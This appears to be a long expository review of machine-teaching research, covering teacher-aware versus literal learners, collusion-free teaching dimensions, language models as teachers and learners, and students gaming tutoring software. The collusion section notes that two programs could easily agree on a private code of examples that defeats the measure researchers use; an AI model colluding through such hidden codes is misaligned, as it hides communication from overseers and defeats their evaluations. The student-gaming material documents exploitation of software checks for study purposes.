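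A naive teacher considers only whether the word in the question is relevant, while a planning teacher considers which question the answer will lead to. If the program asks about an irrelevant word close to the target's neighbourhood, the planning teacher may say yes, even though this is misleading about the word, because it brings the next question closer to the target.

The teacher's steering helped even when the program took the answers literally, and helped much more when the program modelled the steering. With two unrelated options, for instance, a planning teacher says yes to the better one and no to the worse one. A learner that takes these answers literally has to try both options several times, but one that knows the teacher's plan, and expects the teacher to follow it without error, can identify the better option from one answer.

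The same learner did much worse when the teacher was naive, because it read plans into ordinary answers. Peltola and colleagues guarded against this with a mixture of the two models:

$$p(y) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{naive}}(y) + \lambda\,p_{\text{planning}}(y).$$

Here $y$ is the teacher's answer and $\lambda$ is the weight on planning, which the learner estimates from the answers as it goes. In simulations, the mixture did about as well as the correct model with either teacher. Ten students and researchers also found target words faster with the mixture than with a literal learner, and the difference was significant after 12 questions.

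### Which mistake costs more

If a designer doesn't know whether people will teach a program, the program may wrongly assume that a person is teaching, or fail to recognize that they are. Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that the first mistake leads to results at least as bad as the second when the person and the program share the same goal.

Let $T_0$ be a person who simply does a task and $T_1$ one who teaches a literal learner. Let $L_0$ be the literal learner and $L_1$ the learner that expects $T_1$. If $U$ is the shared payoff, then

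$$U(T_1,L_1) \ge U(T_1,L_0) \ge U(T_0,L_0) \ge U(T_0,L_1).$$

The first inequality holds because $L_1$ is the best response to $T_1$. The second holds because the teacher changes behaviour only in ways that don't hurt the literal learner. The third holds because $L_0$ is the best response to $T_0$. A learner that overlooks a teacher gets the second payoff in this chain, and a learner that imagines one gets the last.

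Milli and Dragan illustrate this with a robot that has to infer, from watching someone walk, whether it may cross the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a person who is just walking uses each half the time, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out treating grass as equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is just walking, then assigns probability 2/3 to grass being forbidden, while a teacher-aware robot assigns it probability 1.

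The four pairings can be scored by squared error, which is the square of the probability that the robot gives to the wrong rule, averaged over both rules:

| Person | Literal robot | Teacher-aware robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 0.056 | 0 |
| Just walking | 0.167 | 0.25 |

The theorem ranks the pairings, but which robot to build also depends on what proportion of people teach. With these numbers, the teacher-aware robot has the lower average error only if more than 60% of people are teaching. At exactly 60%, both robots have an average error of 0.1, and a robot that knew the proportion and used a mixture would have 0.083.

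### Real teachers depart from the model

Milli and Dragan then tested the learners on the routes that people had taken through coloured tiles in *Showing versus Doing*. As the theorem predicts, the teacher-aware learner did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. Even with people who were teaching, the literal learner did slightly better than the teacher-aware one. That difference wasn't significant, so the safe conclusion is that modelling the teacher brought no visible benefit.

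The teacher-aware learner did better than the literal learner in simulations where the teachers followed the model exactly, so the problem was that real people didn't. Only 70% of the participants who were asked to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. When the researchers simulated that mix of people, the teacher-aware learner's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. At 90% it would still have done better than the literal learner, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that the researchers didn't identify.

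A mixture model predicted people's behaviour much better, but giving it to the learner did not help here. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's actions better and still be worse for inferring their goals. Suppose people take one action only when they have a certain goal. If the model is wrong about how often they take it, its predictions get worse, but a learner that sees the action can still infer the goal. Inference depends on accurately modelling the actions that people take under more than one goal.

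Other user studies favour teacher-aware programs. Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, built a system that writes a program from a user's examples by inferring which program a sensible user would have chosen those examples to convey. People communicated more effectively with it than with a literal version. The setting may explain the difference in results. The students who taught with arrows could see the learner's beliefs change, while the people on the coloured tiles were demonstrating for another person and never saw that person learn.

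A more exact model isn't always better for these systems either. Vaduguru, Ellis and Pu (2022), in *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications*, replaced the full calculation with an approximation that treats parts of the program separately. The approximation did better on examples written by people, perhaps because people use a similar simplification.

### Errors that more data won't correct

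A literal Bayesian learner recovers from a poor starting belief if it gave the truth some probability and sees enough well-sampled data, but a teacher-aware learner may not. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* analyses a teacher and learner who solve the recursive equations again after every example, starting from the learner's latest beliefs. If both begin with matching assumptions, the learner provably converges on the truth, and in simulations it usually did so faster than ordinary Bayesian inference.

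The researchers then gave the teacher a slightly wrong idea of the learner's initial beliefs. The simulations suggested a bound, which remains a conjecture. If the two sets of beliefs differ by less than $\epsilon$, the learner eventually reaches the truth with a probability above

$$1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\theta(h)},$$

where $\theta(h)$ is the probability that the teacher thinks the learner first gave to the true hypothesis. With $\theta(h) = 0.25$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 80%. A small misunderstanding at the start could therefore leave the learner permanently wrong in up to a fifth of cases.

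Random data has a stronger effect, and this has been proved. If the supposed teacher sends items uniformly at random, the learner still becomes certain of some hypothesis, and its chance of settling on any particular one equals the probability it gave that hypothesis at the start. With four equally plausible hypotheses, it ends up certain of a wrong one three times out of four.

The effects of disagreement about how well each item fits each hypothesis are harder to summarise, because in the simulations some changes to these values hardly affected the success rate and others of the same size reduced it sharply. The researchers also tested a small grid world in which the learner and teacher disagreed slightly about how much a distant reward is worth. Both kinds of inference still worked fairly well, but cooperative inference was less stable.

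### When a literal learner is safer

A literal learner is the safer choice when the designer can't tell whether the data come from a teacher, or when some people teach and others don't. It is also safer when data are plentiful, because modeling the teacher then saves little time, and when a confident mistake would do more harm than slow learning. A system that learns what people want by watching them go about their day meets most of these conditions.

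Modelling the teacher makes more sense when examples are scarce and the teacher's method of choosing them is known, for instance because the teacher is a program. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions*, Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud (2022) tested all four pairings of two kinds of tutor program and two kinds of learner program in a toy task. The best results came from pairing a tutor that avoided ambiguous demonstrations with a learner that took the tutor's choices into account.

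For uncertain cases, a mixture is a reasonable compromise if the designer tests whether it recovers the right answer, not just how well it predicts the teacher. Milli and Dragan suggest keeping the learner simple instead, so that people find it easier to teach. The gain then comes from the person's model of the program, which the person can correct while watching the program learn.

### Language models as learners and teachers

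Language models receive examples in their prompts, so they too could draw conclusions from how someone chose those examples. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, tested the simplest form of this inference. They told five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, that a computer program had produced certain numbers, and asked whether the program would also produce another number. Given 93, 43, 83 and 53, people favour "ends in 3" over "odd numbers", since four odd numbers would rarely all end in 3 by chance.

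The models showed no strong sign of this inference when they answered the question directly. When the prompt listed the properties of each number, their answers moved towards the narrower rule, and GPT-4o's came close to people's. The models apparently could use the coincidence but didn't consider the competing rules on their own. These models are now old. The experiment also never varied who had chosen the numbers, so it doesn't show whether a language model would treat a teacher's examples differently from random ones.

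Research on ordinary messages suggests a similar gap between having information and using it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, could tell from the internal activity of six models whether a user wanted recognition or criticism, but three of the models did not act on this information by default. Training may narrow the gap. In *PragReST* (2026), a model generates its own practice material and learns to consider what a speaker could have said instead, which moved its answers from literal readings towards intended ones.

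Language models can also be the teacher, and the risk then is that they model the student incorrectly. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, had language models watch a simulated learner's route through a network and reveal one link to help it find a better route. Prompts to reason about what the learner didn't know changed how the models approached the task, but did not reliably improve their later teaching and sometimes made it worse.

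In *Teaching the Harness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 profiled a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by probing the reasons for its failures, then wrote reusable instructions for it. The student completed 86.5% of its tasks, compared with 81.0% when the teacher had no profile of it and 75.0% without teaching. When the researchers gave the teacher misleading profiles, none of its 48 proposed instructions passed the system's admission check, so none reached the student.

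## Ruling out a private code between teacher and learner

A teacher and a learner who know each other's methods can manage with few examples, and if they agree on a code, they can always manage with one. Suppose they number all the concepts that might come up and, separately, all the examples. To convey concept number 7, the teacher shows example number 7, and the learner looks up the concept with that number. The content of the example doesn't matter, so a biology teacher could convey "mammal" by showing a pine tree as something that isn't a mammal, as long as the tree and the concept had the same number.

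This is collusion, because the choice of example works as a private code. Researchers in machine teaching want to exclude it because they measure a concept's difficulty by the number of examples needed to teach it, and a code can reduce that number to one for every concept. According to *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, a human teacher might be unable to agree on such a numbering with a machine that represents concepts differently. Two programs may be able to agree on one easily.

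### A learner that keeps its answer

Researchers have no general definition of collusion. The most commonly accepted test comes from Goldman and Mathias's *Teaching a Smarter Learner* (1993; journal version 1996), according to *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion* by Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2023).

In these models, a concept is a set of objects. A labelled example is an object with a label marking it as inside or outside a concept, and it fits every concept for which that label is correct. The concept class is the set of concepts that the teacher and learner both consider possible. The teacher uses a fixed mapping $T$ to assign each concept $C$ a set of correctly labelled examples $T(C)$. The learner $L$ maps each set of examples to a concept, and teaching succeeds if $L(T(C)) = C$ for every concept in the class.

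The Goldman–Mathias criterion adds one condition:

$$L(S) = C \quad \text{for every set of examples } S \text{ that contains } T(C) \text{ and fits } C.$$

Once the teacher's examples have led the learner to the right concept, more true information about that concept must not change the learner's answer.

For example, suppose exactly one of four boxes holds a prize. Teacher and learner agree that "box 2 is empty" means the prize is in box 1, "box 3 is empty" means box 2, "box 4 is empty" means box 3, and "box 1 is empty" means box 4. Now the learner hears that boxes 2 and 4 are both empty. Both statements are true if the prize is in box 1, so the learner should stay with box 1. But they are also true if the prize is in box 3, so the learner should stay with box 3. No learner can do both, so the code fails the test.

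### Teaching with and without preferences

The oldest measure assumes a literal learner, who may settle on any concept that fits the examples. The teacher then has to rule out every other concept. The teaching dimension of a class is the number of examples this takes for the hardest concept:

$$\mathrm{TD}(\mathcal{C}) = \max_{C \in \mathcal{C}} \; \min\{\,|S| : C \text{ is the only concept in } \mathcal{C} \text{ that fits } S\,\}.$$

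Suppose a box holds $m$ fuses, of which at most one is faulty. The possible concepts are the empty set and the $m$ sets containing a single faulty fuse. If fuse 12 is faulty, showing that fuse is enough to identify the concept. If none is faulty, the teacher has to show all $m$ fuses, because after $m-1$ working fuses the last could still be faulty. The teaching dimension is therefore $m$, which is strange for such a simple class. Goldman and Mathias wanted to avoid such results, which arise when a teacher has to succeed with every learner whose answers fit the examples.

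A learner does much better if it assumes that all the fuses work until it hears otherwise. The teacher can then convey "none is faulty" without giving any examples, and "fuse 12 is faulty" still takes one. This is preference-based teaching, in which both sides know a ranking of the concepts and the learner picks the highest-ranked concept that fits the examples. The ranking may leave some concepts unordered, but it must not be circular. The preference-based teaching dimension is the worst-case number of examples under the best possible ranking, which is 1 here. The learner treats the absence of examples as evidence, as the children with the squeaking toy did, but in this case the teacher has agreed to what that absence means.

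Preference-based teaching meets the Goldman–Mathias criterion. Extra examples that fit the right concept can only remove its competitors, so it stays at the top.

For finite classes, another procedure gives the same number. In recursive teaching, the teacher finds the concepts that need the fewest examples, sets them aside, and repeats this with the concepts that remain. With the fuses, the concepts in which exactly one fuse is faulty go first, since each needs only one example. "None is faulty" is then the only concept left and needs no example. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples needed at any stage.

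### Four pairs on a ring

In *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019), Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles asked how few examples a teacher could use and still meet the criterion. Their opening example has four points on a ring, numbered here from 0 to 3. The four concepts are the pairs of neighbours: {0, 1}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 0}.

A literal learner needs two examples, because any one example fits two pairs. For instance, "0 is in" fits both {0, 1} and {3, 0}. Adding "1 is in" leaves only {0, 1}.

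A ranking doesn't help, because at least one concept doesn't rank above any other. Teaching that concept means ruling out all the rest, which takes two examples on this ring.

But the teacher and learner can agree that the teacher will name the point where the pair starts, going clockwise. "0 is in" then means {0, 1}, and "3 is in" means {3, 0}. Although "0 is in" also fits {3, 0}, a teacher who meant {3, 0} would have said "3 is in", which doesn't fit {0, 1}, so the learner can tell the two pairs apart from one example.

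Two concepts clash if each fits the examples used to teach the other. A no-clash teacher chooses examples so that no two concepts clash. The no-clash teaching dimension is the smallest number k such that a no-clash teacher can teach every concept with at most k examples, and it is 1 on the ring.

The saving comes from circular preferences, which preference-based teaching forbids. When the learner hears "1 is in", it prefers {1, 2} to {0, 1}. When it hears "2 is in", it prefers {2, 3} to {1, 2}, and so on round the ring until, hearing "0 is in", it prefers {0, 1} to {3, 0}.

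### Why nothing that meets the criterion needs fewer examples

Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove that a teacher's mapping can meet the Goldman–Mathias criterion with some learner if, and only if, it has no clashes.

Suppose first that a learner succeeds and meets the criterion, but two different concepts $C$ and $C'$ clash. Let $S = T(C) \cup T(C')$ be their combined examples. Each concept fits the other's examples as well as its own, so both fit all of $S$. Since $S$ contains $T(C)$ and fits $C$, the learner must answer $C$. For the same reason, it must answer $C'$. It can give only one answer, so the concepts cannot clash.

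Now suppose the teacher's mapping has no clashes. We can then build a learner that, given a set of examples $S$, answers with a concept $C$ that fits $S$ and whose own examples $T(C)$ are all in $S$. At most one concept qualifies. If two different concepts $C$ and $C'$ both did, $T(C')$ would be part of $S$ and so would fit $C$, and $T(C)$ would likewise fit $C'$, which is a clash. The learner therefore answers correctly when it gets $T(C)$, and it gives the same answer when it gets more examples that fit $C$.

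Every teaching model that meets the criterion must therefore use a no-clash mapping, so none can need fewer examples in the worst case than the best of these mappings. This result concerns only the number of examples, and finding a good mapping can still be very hard. Even deciding whether one example per concept is enough is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist for all classes. An efficient method does exist for preference-based teaching with a fixed number of examples.

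### What the criterion lets through

The criterion still allows some teaching that looks like a code. Suppose two switches, a and b, can each be on or off. A literal learner needs two examples to learn the setting, and so does a learner with a ranking. A no-clash teacher needs one:

| Switches that are on | What the teacher says |
|---|---|
| Neither | "a is off" |
| Only a | "b is off" |
| Only b | "b is on" |
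| Both | "a is on" |

The learner concludes from "b is off" that a is on, although the example doesn't mention a. The label gives one piece of information and the choice of switch gives another. A teacher who pairs up the switches can therefore convey any setting of $m$ switches with $m/2$ examples, rounded up. No mapping without clashes can do this with fewer, because if two settings differ in only one switch, at least one of them needs an example about that switch. Each setting has $m$ such neighbours, so settings need at least $m/2$ examples on average.

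The criterion also leaves a learner exposed to a teacher who follows a different mapping. On the ring, a teacher could name the end of each pair instead of its start. That mapping has no clashes either, and it uses exactly the same four examples:

| What the teacher says | If the teacher names the start | If the teacher names the end |
|---|---|---|
| "0 is in" | {0, 1} | {3, 0} |
| "1 is in" | {1, 2} | {0, 1} |
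| "2 is in" | {2, 3} | {1, 2} |
| "3 is in" | {3, 0} | {2, 3} |

A learner that expects the wrong one of these teachers gets every concept wrong, much as teacher-aware gradient learners went wrong when their teachers did not choose as expected. More true examples may not help. Suppose the teacher means {0, 1} and names its last number, "1 is in", and the learner answers {1, 2}. If the teacher adds that 3 is out, the learner keeps its wrong answer, because {1, 2} also excludes 3. Only an example that contradicts {1, 2}, such as "2 is out", would change the answer. The criterion guarantees a stable answer only when the examples include those that the learner's own mapping assigns to the right concept.

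Fallat and colleagues argue that the information teacher and learner need to settle which mapping they are using could itself count as collusion. They therefore propose a stronger condition, which for a finite class requires that no other correct mapping can convey the concepts with the same collection of example sets. The ring mapping fails this condition because moving every example one step round the circle of preferences produces the other mapping. The fuse mapping passes because "fuse 12 is faulty" can only mean that fuse 12 is faulty, which leaves silence to mean that no fuse is faulty.

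This stronger condition brings back the ranking. Fallat and colleagues prove that, for finite classes, a teacher can meet it with at most $k$ examples per concept exactly when the preference-based teaching dimension is at most $k$. Avoiding this kind of confusion therefore takes one extra example on the ring, and twice as many examples for an even number of switches. They also describe a family of classes in which preference-based teaching needs at least four times as many examples as no-clash teaching, and cite a 2022 construction by Simon in which the gap grows without limit. Even the stronger condition assumes that the learner knows which example sets the teacher uses.

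Mansouri, Simon and colleagues object in *On Batch Teaching with Sample Complexity Bounded by VCD* that the original criterion rules out some natural teaching. They imagine a teacher who asks a student to prove a theorem from premises A, B and C. The student finds a proof that uses only A and B. Although C is true and consistent with the proof, the student reasonably begins to doubt the proof, because a teacher would presumably not have mentioned C for nothing. A learner who expects every example to matter can therefore violate the criterion without any secret agreement.

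They propose three other conditions. Adding concepts to a class should never make it easier to teach, and neither should removing objects, as long as the remaining objects still distinguish all the concepts. The examples for one concept should also never be contained in the examples for another. These conditions are weak safeguards on their own. For instance, a numbered code that gives each concept a different single example satisfies the last one, because no single example contains another.

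### When order matters

Under the Goldman–Mathias criterion, the learner's answer depends only on which examples it has. This suits a teacher who gives all the examples at once. But many learners revise a current guess as each example arrives, so the same examples can lead to different answers. On the ring, a learner that currently guesses {0, 1} may keep that guess when given the example "1 is in", while one that guesses {2, 3} may move to {1, 2}. The teacher can also use the order of the examples to send a message, since three examples can come in six orders.

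*Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, 2019) therefore gives a separate definition for sequences. Once the learner's preferences single out one hypothesis, the learner must keep it as long as all later examples fit it. For learners that ignore their current guess, the definition reduces to the Goldman–Mathias criterion.

A simple learner that keeps its current guess until an example contradicts it, a strategy known as "win-stay, lose-shift", always passes. The researchers still regard collusion in sequences as poorly understood. One warning sign would be a method that could teach every class, however complex, with some fixed number of examples. Their definition rules this out, because the number of examples needed for $d$ independent switches must grow at least in proportion to $d/\log d$. That is still slower growth than the $d/2$ examples a no-clash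 teacher needs, so sequences can convey more per example.

### Chosen examples and random examples

A helpful teacher should need no more examples than a learner would need if the examples were chosen at random. Researchers make this comparison precise with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how hard a class of concepts is to learn from random examples. A class shatters a set of objects if its concepts pick out every possible subset of that set, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

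The ring class shatters the points 0 and 1, because {0, 1} contains both, {3, 0} contains only 0, {1, 2} contains only 1, and {2, 3} contains neither. Shattering three points would take eight concepts, and the class has only four, so its VC dimension is 2. The fuse class has VC dimension 1, because two fuses are never both faulty.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked whether the no-clash teaching dimension is ever larger than the VC dimension. The no-clash dimension can be much smaller. For example, if a class has a high VC dimension, adding to each concept an object that belongs to no other concept makes every concept identifiable from one example but leaves the VC dimension unchanged.

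Recursive teaching sometimes needs more examples than the VC dimension. The smallest case is Warmuth's class, which is defined on five points arranged in a ring. Its ten concepts are the five pairs of neighbours and the same five pairs with the opposite point added. The class has VC dimension 2, but any two labelled points fit at least two of the ten concepts. A teacher therefore cannot single out any concept with two examples, so recursive teaching needs three, while a no-clash teacher needs only two.

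| Class | VC dimension | Teaching dimension | Preference-based or recursive | No-clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one of $m$ fuses is faulty | 1 | $m$ | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbouring pairs on a ring of four | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Any setting of $m$ switches | $m$ | $m$ | $m$ | $m/2$, rounded up |
| Warmuth's class | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The best general guarantee is far looser than these examples suggest. An early bound in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) depended slightly on the number of concepts. Chen, Cheng and Tang removed that dependence, but their bound grew exponentially with the VC dimension $d$. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) proved that the recursive teaching dimension grows at most with the square of $d$. The bound is about $39.4d^2 - 3.6d$, and it also holds for no-clash teaching, which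 never needs more examples than recursive teaching. For $d = 2$ it allows 150 examples, although nobody has found a class of that dimension in which a no-clash teacher needs more than two.

Two known methods need no more examples than the VC dimension, $d$, but both fall outside the Goldman–Mathias setting. Mansouri, Chen and colleagues constructed sequential learners. Mansouri, Simon and colleagues constructed a learner that receives all its examples at once and meets their three conditions but not the criterion.

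A similar question concerns sample compression, which means keeping a few examples from a larger sample and recovering all its labels from them. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (2026) shows that the number of examples kept can grow no faster than about $d^2 \log^2 d$, where the previous general bound was exponential in $d$. But the best compression scheme for a class can be a code of the kind that Goldman and Mathias wanted to exclude. For five switches, the best scheme needs only two examples, while any teacher who meets the criterion needs three.

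*The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, a preprint by Liu and Li dated April 2026, claims a proof for all finite classes, but the argument fails. Their method is to find a set of $d$ labelled examples that fits exactly one concept, assign the set to that concept, remove the concept and repeat. They argue that such a set always exists, but in Warmuth's class, where $d = 2$, every labelled pair fits at least two concepts, so the method cannot start. If the method worked, it would also show that recursive teaching never needs more than $d$ examples, which Warmuth's class disproves.

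*On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) reports that the question was still open in October 2026, and settles it for one family of classes. These classes are based on networks that can be drawn without crossing lines, and each concept consists of one point and all the points directly connected to it. A no-clash teacher never needs more than two examples for these classes, and the number needed stays within the VC dimension. The best earlier bound was five examples. Deciding whether one example is enough is NP-hard even for these classes.

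## Students who exploit tutoring software, and what reduces it

Collusion takes two parties, but a student can exploit tutoring software alone by finding out which actions make it reveal an answer or move on to the next topic. The software records only clicks and answers, so a student who does this can leave much the same record as one who has learned the material.

### How a tutor estimates mastery

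Many tutoring programs move students on once they appear to have mastered a skill, such as choosing a scale for the axis of a graph. A common way to judge mastery is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson developed in the 1990s. The program estimates the probability that the student has mastered each skill and updates that estimate after every answer.

The calculation needs four numbers. $P(L)$ is the current probability of mastery. The guess rate $g$ is the chance that a student without the skill answers correctly anyway, and the slip rate $s$ is the chance that a student with the skill gets it wrong. The learning rate $t$ is the chance that a student who lacks the skill picks it up while working on the problem. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

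$$P(L \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{P(L)(1-s)}{P(L)(1-s) + (1-P(L))\,g}.$$

The program then allows for learning:

$$P(L)_{\text{new}} = P(L \mid \text{correct}) + \big(1 - P(L \mid \text{correct})\big)\,t.$$

Suppose the starting probability is 0.4, with a guess rate of 0.25, a slip rate of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1. Three correct answers in a row have this effect:

| Correct answer | Estimate before | After Bayes' rule | After allowing for learning |
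|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.400 | 0.706 | 0.735 |
| Second | 0.735 | 0.909 | 0.918 |
| Third | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

MATHia, a mathematics tutor for US schools and the successor to the Cognitive Tutor, treats a skill as mastered when its estimate reaches 0.95, according to *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time* (Levin, Baker and colleagues, 2022). At that threshold, the student in the example would finish the skill after three answers. If the first answer had been wrong, the estimate would have dropped to 0.17, and the student would then have needed four correct answers to pass.

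The formula does not account for how a student got an answer. A student who copies from a friend will be right whether or not they have the skill, so a correct answer is no evidence of mastery. To represent this, the program would need a guess rate of 0.9, the same as the chance that a student with the skill answers correctly. Three correct answers would then raise the estimate only to 0.56, entirely because of the assumed learning. With the guess rate left at 0.25, the program applies the wrong likelihood to the evidence, as does a learner who misjudges how a teacher picked the examples.

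### Clicking through hints and guessing systematically

Tutoring programs typically give hints in stages. An early hint might restate the goal of the step, a later one explains how to reach it, and the last one, called the bottom-out hint, gives the answer. Some students click through the hints without reading them until the answer appears. Others guess systematically, for instance by entering 1, 2, 3 and so on, or by ticking each box in turn, until the program accepts an answer.

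Baker's retrospective, *Gaming the System*, traces the first report of such behaviour to 1973, when students worked with computers by teletype. One high-school student called it "sleazing". The researchers who popularised the term "gaming the system" in 2004 distinguish it from cheating because it exploits loopholes in the rules without breaking them.

The designers of the Cognitive Tutor had anticipated some of this. The program judged mastery by the student's first try at each step, so a correct answer after ten wrong ones earned no credit. Asking for a hint on the first try counted as a wrong answer. MATHia is more lenient. By 2021, it gave full credit for a correct answer after the first hint, left its estimate of mastery unchanged for one after a middle hint, and counted only the bottom-out hint as an error.

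Blind guessing on the first try is also a poor strategy. A student with a one-in-four chance on each question would guess three in a row correctly only once in 64 attempts, on average.

Yet a patient student who games the tutor could still reach the next lesson without learning the current one. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) explains that the tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, which the student may remember. Teachers also reported moving students on so that they wouldn't fall too far behind the class.

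### Gaming and test scores

In the same study, Baker and colleagues followed 70 students aged about 12 to 14 through a short lesson on scatterplots. Observers watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, in a fixed order and using peripheral vision, so that nobody could tell who was being watched. The students took a test before and after using the tutor.

The average score rose from 40% on the first test to 71% on the final one. But students whom the observers saw gaming more often tended to have lower final scores, with a correlation of −0.38. This link remained after the researchers adjusted for first-test scores and general achievement in the course. Students spent far more time chatting about other things than gaming (11% compared with 3%), but the correlation between chatting and final scores was weaker and not significant.

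The eight students who gamed most scored 44% on the final test, compared with 78% for the 53 students whom the observers never saw gaming. Much of that gap existed before the lesson, when the same groups scored 8% and 49% on the first test. A fairer comparison is with the 24 students who started out knowing equally little but never gamed. They averaged 68% on the final test. This 24-point difference is large, but it could be due to chance because one group had only eight students (p = 0.10).

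The study also can't show that gaming causes poor learning. Baker and colleagues suggest that students who game may care more about finishing than about understanding, and so learn less even when they aren't gaming. Or they may game on the steps they find hardest, where skipping the work hurts their learning most. Boredom with the subject is a less likely explanation, because students who gamed heavily spent no more time than others chatting, daydreaming and the like.

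### How common it is

Estimates of how much students game tutoring software vary with the software and with how long researchers watch. *Visual Feedback for Gaming Prevention in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Walonoski, 2006) found very little gaming in classes using ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor. *The Effect of Assistance on Gamers* (Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, 2024) searched the same system's records for short bursts of gaming and found at least one for nearly every student. The highest rate comes from a small study of a chemistry tutor, *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026).

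| Study | How the researchers identified gaming | Share of observations | Share of students who gamed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Watching in class | 3% | 24% |
| Walonoski | Watching in class | 2% | About 5% |
| Levin and colleagues, 2021 data | Reading samples of activity logs | 5% | Not given |
| Vanacore and colleagues | Applying fixed rules to activity logs | 5% | 94% |
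| Zhang and colleagues | Reading activity logs | 33% | Not given |

The 24% and the 94% are closer than they look, because Baker and colleagues watched each student for less than three minutes in total, while Vanacore and colleagues had about 230 clips of 20 seconds for each student. With that many clips, a detector that wrongly flagged one clip in a hundred would still flag about 90% of students who never exploited the software at least once. The share of time students spend exploiting the software is therefore more informative than the share of students who ever do it. Zhang and colleagues put the share of time at around 3–10% in many earlier studies and 20–40% in tutors built like theirs, which break each problem into small steps and offer hints.

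The software's design seems to matter more than the student's personality. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which features of the software accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as traits such as interest in mathematics. In the ASSISTments data, nobody gamed on about three quarters of the problems. Students gamed more when they had to tick all the correct options than when they had to type a number.

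### What students are thinking while they game

Zhang and colleagues found that students think while gaming the chemistry tutor. They asked nine undergraduates and one graduate student to talk aloud as they used it to convert quantities. Separately, the researchers divided the activity logs into 117 clips of eight actions each and judged that 39 showed gaming.

Students spoke more during gaming clips, averaging 105 words compared with 74 in other clips. They read out or restated information from the program in 46% of gaming clips, compared with 24% of the others, and they noticed errors somewhat more often. They planned less, describing how they would solve the problem in 21% of gaming clips compared with 27% of the others. One student read out a hint about where a number might go and then said, "I'll just put 3204 here."

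Part of this result follows from how the researchers defined gaming. They identified it by looking for repeated hints and rapid attempts, so the clips they chose were bound to contain more hints to read and more errors to notice. The drop in planning is more informative, although it comes from only ten people.

Walonoski compared survey answers from 365 students with how much each had gamed the software. Heavy gamers more often said they found the problems frustratingly hard and wanted to get through as many as possible. They were less likely to believe that hard work would make them good at mathematics. But they agreed more strongly than other students that their goal was to learn new things, so a simple lack of interest doesn't describe them well.

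### What students know about the rules

Students who game the software have clearly learned something about how it gives help and when it lets them advance. They act as if they know that the last hint contains the answer and that wrong guesses carry little penalty. In *The Help Tutor*, Roll, Aleven and McLaren also list mistaken beliefs that would explain patterns in students' activity logs, including that asking for a hint always lowers the software's estimate of a student's skill and that making an error is better than asking for a hint. In the Cognitive Tutor of that time, a hint on the first try did lower the estimate, but a wrong answer lowered it just as much. The researchers inferred these beliefs from what students did, so the evidence for them is weaker than if students had stated them.

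Habit could explain some of this behaviour, but not all of it. Baker reports that students whose teacher tells them to stop gaming typically start again as soon as the teacher walks away, so they are adjusting to whether the teacher is watching.

There is much less evidence that students understand how the software selects problems. The clearest case comes from *A Multi-Pronged Redesign to Reduce Gaming the System*, in which Li, Zou and colleagues studied the Chinese learning platform Kupei in after-school centres. Some students typed random answers in one practice set after another until questions they had already seen reappeared. They could then answer from memory or look up the solutions in their problem history. To do this deliberately, a student has to notice that the program reuses a limited set of questions. Li and colleagues worked from activity logs and did not ask students what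 they had noticed.

None of these studies tested whether students fail on purpose to get easier work. They would have little reason to in a program that uses mastery learning, where a wrong answer brings more practice on the same skill, but on an adaptive test it brings an easier question.

### Delaying hints and giving unrequested help

One simple remedy is to delay hints. Murray and VanLehn (2005), in *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help*, discouraged students from asking for unnecessary help, while the program offered some help automatically. According to Vanacore and colleagues, students were told to use hints only if they truly needed them and had to wait ten seconds for each one.

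The students asked for help much less often, but they did no better overall. Those who knew least may have benefited, although the sample was too small to be sure. Students who asked for less help scored higher on the final test, but that is weak evidence for the remedy, since students who already understand the material need less help. Li and colleagues add that some students responded to the delay by finding another way to game the software.

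Delays also waste the time of honest students who have no idea how to begin and should ask for help at once. Baker and colleagues warned in 2004 that blocking one form of gaming after another could start an arms race and make the software worse for the majority who don't game.

MATHia now makes students wait a few seconds between hints. In Levin and colleagues' samples, gaming appeared in 5.5% of clips from 2005 and 5.2% of clips from 2021. Too much else changed in those 16 years to tell from this comparison whether the delays work, but they evidently did not end gaming.

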